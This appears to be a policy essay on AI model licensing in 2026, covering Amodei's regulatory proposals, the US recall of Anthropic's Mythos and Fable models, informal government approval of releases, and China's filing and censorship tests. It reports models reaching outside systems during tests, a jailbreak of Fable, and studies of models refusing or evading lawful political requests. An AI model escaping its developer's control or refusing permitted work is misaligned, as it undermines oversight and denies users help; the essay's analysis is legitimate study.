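The requirement to admit outside evaluators would give them roughly the access an employee has. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks. The evaluators could observe a great deal but would have no power of their own to stop a project.

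Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This would be a real restriction, but if the law fixes the length of the wait, it would end without any official's approval. Officials would have discretion only over which models count as much more capable.

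The other two principles come much closer to a licence. Government agencies, or private testers licensed by them, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could then block a commercial release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". To manage the industry's overall pace, he prefers to have a qualified agency stop models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. He had also considered a cap on the computing used for research.

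Parekh concludes that these two parts together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even when no disaster was imminent. That seems right, though how close depends on the details. The system resembles the drug law of 1938 if a company may proceed unless the agency objects by a deadline, but it is a full licensing regime if the company must wait for approval.

### Who supported it

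Other AI leaders have backed Amodei's general direction more clearly than his legislation. Altman endorsed the September essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four biggest developers as setting aside years of feuds to support slower development. At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

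On the day of the November outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was no way forward without regulation. In these statements, none of the four committed to an agency that can forbid a training run.

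Some people who want stronger rules were also dissatisfied. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the outline a step in the right direction but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

### The draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

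Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

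Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. He thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no federal law, because it would displace so many state rules. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

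The November outline is tougher. A model could be blocked if its risk is "unacceptable", even if the danger isn't imminent. Parekh reports that Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits.

Under the draft's payment clause, an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment. But a developer can still capture its evaluator if it also chooses the firm, because one that gives harsh assessments may not get next year's contract.

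### The accusation of capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and that it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

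The strength of Sacks's objection depends largely on which models the law covers. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, where such costs are small compared with the cost of training, and few companies' custom models would count as frontier models. The objection becomes much stronger if the law treats each customised version of a frontier model as a new model that needs its own tests, or if officials later extend the rules to smaller models. Officials would face pressure to extend them, because safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

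Anthropic also has a plausible commercial motive for supporting regulation. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that, unless its revenue keeps accelerating, Anthropic needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. Karpf (2026), who wants AI regulated, observed in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

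But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily help the leader. If Anthropic has to wait two or three months before using its best model for research and a developer just behind the frontier doesn't, that developer could close part of the gap. Amodei's answer includes tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would protect Anthropic's lead more directly than the testing rules would. They also serve safety, because a slowdown at home achieves less if a foreign developer can copy the results and keep advancing.

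A company can profit from a rule that the public needs. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them in 1986, while it was developing substitutes to sell. Amodei's possible gains are a good reason to examine his proposal closely, but they don't show whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify it.

The same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave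 $20 million to an opposing group.

Many large AI developers resist regulation, which would be odd if it reliably enriched them. Stigler's theory can explain this resistance, since the California bill would have put duties on the largest developers without keeping anyone else out of the market. But if the theory can explain a company's support for a rule and its opposition to one equally well, neither is good evidence of capture. Lobbying may also partly explain why the United States has no federal licensing law.

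### Telling capture from sincere support

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should have a defensible account of what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended the shift and was effective enough to cause it.

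By that standard, nobody can yet say that Amodei's plan is capture. Anthropic has tried to influence policy, but there is no statute or agency to examine, and people disagree sharply about what the public interest requires. Sacks's charge is better understood as a prediction about what such a law would do.

Some evidence about sincerity is already available. A company that only wants an advantage should avoid taking on burdens before a law imposes them on its rivals too. Sacks made a version of this point in September when he said that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic has taken on some burdens voluntarily. It has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones and has given outside evaluators access to its work. Stanton reports that it also postponed its next training run from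 November to January. These are real burdens, though the voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require. Karpf notes in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

A company's private requests are more revealing than what it publishes. The confidential October draft counts against Anthropic because it set a higher bar for blocking a model than the chief executive's public outline did six weeks later. Cimino said the two differed because some of the newer ideas weren't yet ready for legislative language. The next version Anthropic gives Congress will be a fair test of that explanation.

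Legislators could better test whether a company supports licensing for safety reasons by offering amendments that keep the safety requirements but remove the competitive advantage. For instance, they could pay for small applicants' tests or let any qualified newcomer challenge a standard that an established company wrote. A company that cares mainly about safety has little reason to object. It also matters whether a company keeps its position when its interests change. Many people will see Altman's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025 as a bad sign, although he may simply have changed his mind.

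Once a licensing body exists, researchers could compare how it treats established companies and newcomers whose models get similar test results. If it favours the established companies, the cause could be capture or public pressure, which seems to have favoured early entrants at the FDA. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the body's records of who asked for each rule, what evidence they supplied, and what officials changed in response.

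## How the power to refuse approval gives a government control over AI companies

Companies may influence the officials who approve their models, but those officials also gain power over the companies. A developer that can't release a model without official consent will work to get it. If a fixed rule determines the decision, the developer can only meet the rule. If officials have discretion to decide without such a rule, the developer can also try to please them, and they can then ask for things that have little to do with safety. In 2026 American officials gained this kind of power over the leading AI companies without a licensing statute.

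### How officials can trade consent for concessions

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much an official could ask for. Let L be what a company would lose if the official held up its model. Let r be the chance of a hold-up if the company turns down a request, and s the chance if it agrees. Agreeing makes financial sense as long as its cost, c, is small enough:

c < (r − s) × L

Suppose a two-month delay would cost a company $800 million, and agreeing to an official's request would lower the chance of a delay from 30% to 10%. The company should be willing to give up as much as $160 million to keep the official happy. It might do so by dropping a lawsuit or keeping quiet about a policy it dislikes.

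This power depends on the difference between r and s, so a strict regulator may have less of it than a lenient one. If a regulator rejects nine models out of ten on the results of a published test, a company gains nothing by doing the regulator favours. But a regulator that approves almost everything can get companies to do a great deal for it if its rare refusals fall on those that have annoyed it.

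Courts reduce this power mostly by ruling quickly. If a judge would overturn an improper refusal within two weeks, the company in the example stands to lose about $200 million and would concede at most $40 million. A favourable ruling after a year would help the company little, since competitors would have released better models by then.

An official can also favour one company by delaying approval of its rivals' products, which gives it a head start. Officials seldom have to carry out a threat. Once they have taken one company's product off the market, the others raise their estimates of r and become more cooperative. No refusal is recorded when companies cooperate, so a count of refused applications would understate the licensing body's power.

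The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power for some later administration, however good the intentions behind it. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because legislators can limit officials' discretion by writing clear criteria. But they also have a good reason to leave some discretion, since an official who can act only on listed dangers can't respond to unlisted ones.

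### Claude Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so Anthropic restricted it to selected companies and agencies, which used it to fix flaws in their own systems and browsers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing. At that stage Anthropic, not the government, decided who had access.

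The security concern was serious. A briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee warned that such models can find previously unknown flaws, write programs that exploit them, and carry out complex attacks with little human help. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) adds that several public models could spot flaws, but Mythos could also link them into a working attack. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use it before defenders have fixed any flaws. Giving defenders early access is a sensible precaution, and Anthropic had already chosen to do so.

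On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a part in these decisions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with the government. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

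The order also states that one of its sections does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought officials had treated it unfairly couldn't use the order as grounds to sue.

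Some supporters of stronger rules saw the order as a first step. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the government benchmark as something a workable mandatory system could be built on. An article in Just Security noted that companies often adopt voluntary rules out of self-interest, and predicted that the order would empower both the White House and the industry.

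### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the government. It told the company to suspend all access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

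The department used export controls. American law can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and it also counts giving the technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. American customers could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no practical way to exclude every foreign national at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. The disclaimer in the June order did not prevent this, because officials had used a different legal power.

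According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It said the officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the method essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, the company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier model releases.

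Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account against evidence that officials gave only by word of mouth. Its complaint about the standard is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how bad this jailbreak was. Anthropic doubted that any developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If it is right, and any jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, officials could recall whichever model they chose.

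The government had better reasons for acting than its letter suggested. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also gave warnings, and that officials thought Anthropic had given access to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An official who believes hostile hackers could misuse a model already on sale can't spend months drafting a regulation. Later events strengthened the case for a quick way to stop a model. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

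But nationality was a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and the directive also cut off foreign defenders. The European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same government was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while barring close allies from the models. Officials may have restricted access by nationality simply because the quickest legal power they had worked that way.

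### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Semafor quotes him as writing that "a license will no longer be required" to give them the model. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again, but the letter didn't mention Fable.

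Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed "to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases". This is the clearest sign of a bargain in the episode. While withholding approval for two models, officials obtained a promise that covered future ones. Anthropic made that promise during daily talks with officials who could keep its best products off the market, though it may have been an easy one to make, since the company had said for some time that it wanted government testing.

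OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman began his announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. According to Stratfor, OpenAI added that it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

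No published order required OpenAI to wait. It had seen the government shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress is certain that the company took note, which seems a fair guess. OpenAI may also have shared the officials' concern about hackers, but it would have behaved the same way if it had acted only out of fear.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to public use the next day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it had new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed users to weaker models more often. Anthropic also began working with the government on a shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

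When a company needs consent that officials can give or withhold as they like, it is hard to tell whether a generous offer to the government is a concession or an ordinary business decision. Kahn relays a Financial Times report from that week that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, as part of a plan to ask other AI companies for the same. Altman has argued that public ownership would spread the benefits of AI. Kahn thought it no coincidence that such a deal could also improve OpenAI's relations with the administration, though he does not tie the stake to the approval of GPT-5.6.

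### Was it retaliation?

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over that label in court. The directive came two days after Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models, which the White House opposed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models, but he still called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

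The public evidence doesn't establish that the government was retaliating against Anthropic, and other facts count against it. The directive followed a specific warning from outside the government. Officials lifted it in less than three weeks and asked OpenAI to hold back its own model in the meantime. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries, so part of the government depended on the company's work. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long history of targeting its enemies, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

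The officials' motive may not matter much to other developers. If developers think there is a fair chance that criticism of the White House contributed to Anthropic's trouble, they raise their estimate of r and have a reason to keep quiet. Officials could dispel the suspicion by publishing the evidence behind a decision and the standard they applied. Otherwise, an official who acted purely for security reasons may gain the same influence over developers as one who acted to punish criticism.

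### The unpublished framework

ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that in July officials also began deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by its deadline of 1 August. The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry still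 didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. In September, groups from the left and right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders couldn't find out.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the government published its exact tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and hackers might learn which abilities worry defenders most. These reasons don't apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, how officials pick the trusted partners, or what a company can do if it disagrees, because publishing those rules would help an attacker very little.

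The secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have read the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can plan its next model around the thresholds, while a smaller one has to guess whether they apply to it. Political control can therefore add to market concentration, even if officials don't intend it and never refuse a small company approval.

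On 29 September the administration moved, at least in public, towards self-regulation. Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and make a committee of the board responsible for all of it. None of the four requires an official's consent. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that he announced no means of enforcement. The accord imposed nothing new on the companies, and officials kept both the August framework and the export controls.

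The next big release, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, followed the same pattern. Google announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to a group of cyber defenders. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing, according to TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon*. On 10 November, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google may have staged the release out of its own caution or because officials wanted it to. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot read the framework.

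| Model | Restricted from | Wider access | Days | Basis of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July (public use) | 19 | Commerce Department directive |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 8 July (reported approval) | 12 | Government request |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November (public use) | 13 | Google's announced plan |

These delays were short. The longest lasted about a sixth of the four-month lead that the best closed models are said to have over open ones. But Anthropic couldn't know on 12 June that it would have Fable back in 19 days, so it had to negotiate as if the wait might be much longer.

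### Why critics called it licensing

Two think tanks with different views on AI regulation both concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing regime without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, which leans left, wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, while the Cato Institute opposes most regulation and considers drug-style approval a bad model for AI. Kahn, an editor at Fortune, also called it "essentially a licensing regime" and said officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along.

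The Center for American Progress concedes that none of the administration's nominally voluntary steps amounted to licensing on its own. But it argues that together they let the administration do what a licensing body does, which is to set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early, and decide when the public can have it. Cato adds that a company that declines the voluntary tests now has reason to expect punishment.

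A good test of whether the system was de facto licensing is whether a company could have gone ahead without the government's consent. Anthropic couldn't legally have given Fable to foreign nationals after 12 June, so the label fits that case well. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it would have taken a large risk. There isn't enough public information to judge the case of Gemini 4 Carbon. The system was clearly de facto licensing in June and July, and may have become something looser by the autumn.

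Cato went further and judged the informal system worse in some ways than a formal one. It argues that even an agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, stay within powers that Congress has spelled out, give public reasons, and face appeals from the companies it refuses. Anthropic had none of these protections. It learned of the accusation from a letter without details and got its models back through private talks. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that some AI leaders who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

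Cato is right about fairness and predictability, but a formal system could easily cost the industry more. The informal one delayed a few models by two or three weeks each. A drug-style review could last for months, and it would apply to every covered model instead of only the few that raised concerns. A later president can also drop an informal practice much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. In terms of the earlier calculation, formal review would probably raise the cost of delay for everyone while reducing what a company could gain by pleasing officials. Critics who worry mainly about political control should therefore prefer the formal system, but those who worry about the number of developers might not.

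The United States hasn't tried a statutory licensing body with published criteria for AI, so the episode can't show how one would behave. Such a body would at least have to explain why it treated two similar models differently. But a statute alone wouldn't be enough. Legislation also authorized the export controls that took Fable off the market, and the Civil Aeronautics Board operated under a statute throughout the decades when it kept new airlines off the main routes. Both laws left officials wide discretion over what the public interest required.

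VandeHei and Allen reported in December that the leading developers were calling for strict limits on AI. The experience of 2026 may partly explain why. A company that already needs unwritten permission gives up less by accepting a written rule, and it gains a standard it can hold officials to. On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic had already said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

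## How licence conditions can control what an AI model says

The obvious way for a licensing body to judge a model is to ask it questions and check the answers. If officials ask about nerve agents, the developer will train the model to refuse to help make them, and it can use the same methods to train in the answers officials prefer if they also ask about the head of state. Censors then don't have to read individual conversations, because a model that passed the test will behave in much the same way in all of them.

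China runs the most developed system of this kind. Its tests cover political content alongside discrimination, privacy and copyright, and a company must satisfy officials on all of these before it offers a chatbot to the public.

### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. In effect, developers need approval to release a service to the public, but they don't need a licence to train a model.

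Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials could plausibly apply that phrase to almost any popular chatbot. They can suspend a service if its provider breaks the rules and won't correct the problem, and they can block a foreign service that doesn't comply.

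The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices social media, makes the decision. A company applies through the CAC's local office and completes its filing with the national one. An app that only uses a model that has completed this process needs a simpler, local registration.

In practice, China's "filing" requirement works as a licence, though the word suggests something like the disclosure statement that New York requires. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that most generative models in China needed the CAC's approval before release (excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). The Financial Times reported the same week that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies with batches of questions, many of them political (Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). One company told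 the newspaper that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and had passed after some "guessing and adjusting", according to Euronews (2024). A developer that has to guess what officials object to has good reason to block more than the rules require.

### How the tests work

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the assessment in detail and lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. Most of the list would be familiar to compliance lawyers in the EU or California. Even the "socialist core values" group includes terrorism and obscenity, though it also includes "harming the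 national image", which officials can interpret broadly.

The controls begin with the training data. A company has to sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which includes all the political risks. It must then filter everything that remains. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then test it again, which amounts to advising companies to train for the test.

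The finished model then faces three tests:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Companies may need far more questions than these minimums. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2024 the CAC was asking them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined were political.

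The third test limits how often a model may refuse questions that it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and in a sample of 300 the model may refuse no more than 15. Without this limit, a developer could train a model to refuse anything that sounded political. The limit helps users to some extent, since it discourages nervous developers from blocking harmless questions about history. But it also means that a developer has to train the model to discuss the political system in terms that officials accept. That is a stronger form of control than refusal, because someone who gets a fluent answer may not notice what is missing.

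The controls continue after release. Companies must screen what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least weekly, so they can probably block a newly sensitive subject within days without retraining the model.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. Officials do enforce some of the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July 2026.

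Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard. Companies can therefore strongly influence how a test works while the state decides its purpose.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that had been censored on social media. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

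When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who called for an end to one-party rule, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

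Chinese models might also refuse more because they learned from different text or served a different market. Pan and Xu checked this in two ways. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed the refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also considerably smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. Both results suggest developers are deliberately restricting politically sensitive answers. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least, though its academic origins could explain that. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

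Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. In English, four leading Chinese models refused 86% of the Chinese versions, 24% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the invented ones. Kimi, a model from Moonshot, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

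The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media likewise found that censors worried more about collective action than about complaints. But 42% is still a lot of refusals for criticism alone. Three of the four models weren't mistaking the criticism for organising, since in a separate test they correctly recognised it as non-mobilising 95% of the time. A developer that fears punishment for one bad answer, and expects little trouble over an unnecessary refusal, would probably train a model to behave this way.

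Some of Liu and colleagues' results are less clear. On a broader set of harmful requests, Chinese models seemed to refuse political ones disproportionately, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance. When they repeated the main experiment in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings was much smaller, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. Such evasions made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals understates the control.

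### Slanted answers without a licence

The four American models that Liu and colleagues tested showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, although no American law required these refusals.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports on two other studies of this problem in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. In the first, published in Nature, researchers further trained an open-weight Meta model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. It then gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. They also found that GPT-4o's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 84% of the time. In the second, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The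 models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can avoid the problem.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian. According to Merits & Tree, the lower house of Russia's parliament didn't pass its bill regulating AI until July 2026. Some of the refusals in the study may only reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, since a response saying that the model has no information about a politician can count as a refusal. Still, Russian developers evidently became cautious without a model licensing law.

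Some of the slant in Chinese models would probably remain even if China abolished its filing system, because decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that developers train on, and the companies that build the models would still answer to the same government. No study has yet measured how much the filing system adds to the slant.

### Political control in a crowded market

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or features that run on filed models. These figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of new filings has risen each year. Pan and Xu cite 238 in 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025 and a running total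 of 748. That leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026.

These are counts of services, and a large company can file several. Few of the services are frontier models. The CAC also does not report how many applications failed or were abandoned, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers the process deterred. Even so, a market with more than a thousand approved services is very different from one with the handful of licence holders that critics of American licensing expect, and all of those services are subject to the same political rules.

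Under the lighter registration for apps, a small company can build on a filed model instead of developing its own, which keeps the cost of entry low. But its app also inherits whatever the developer trained the model to refuse, so officials can influence hundreds of products by testing one popular model.

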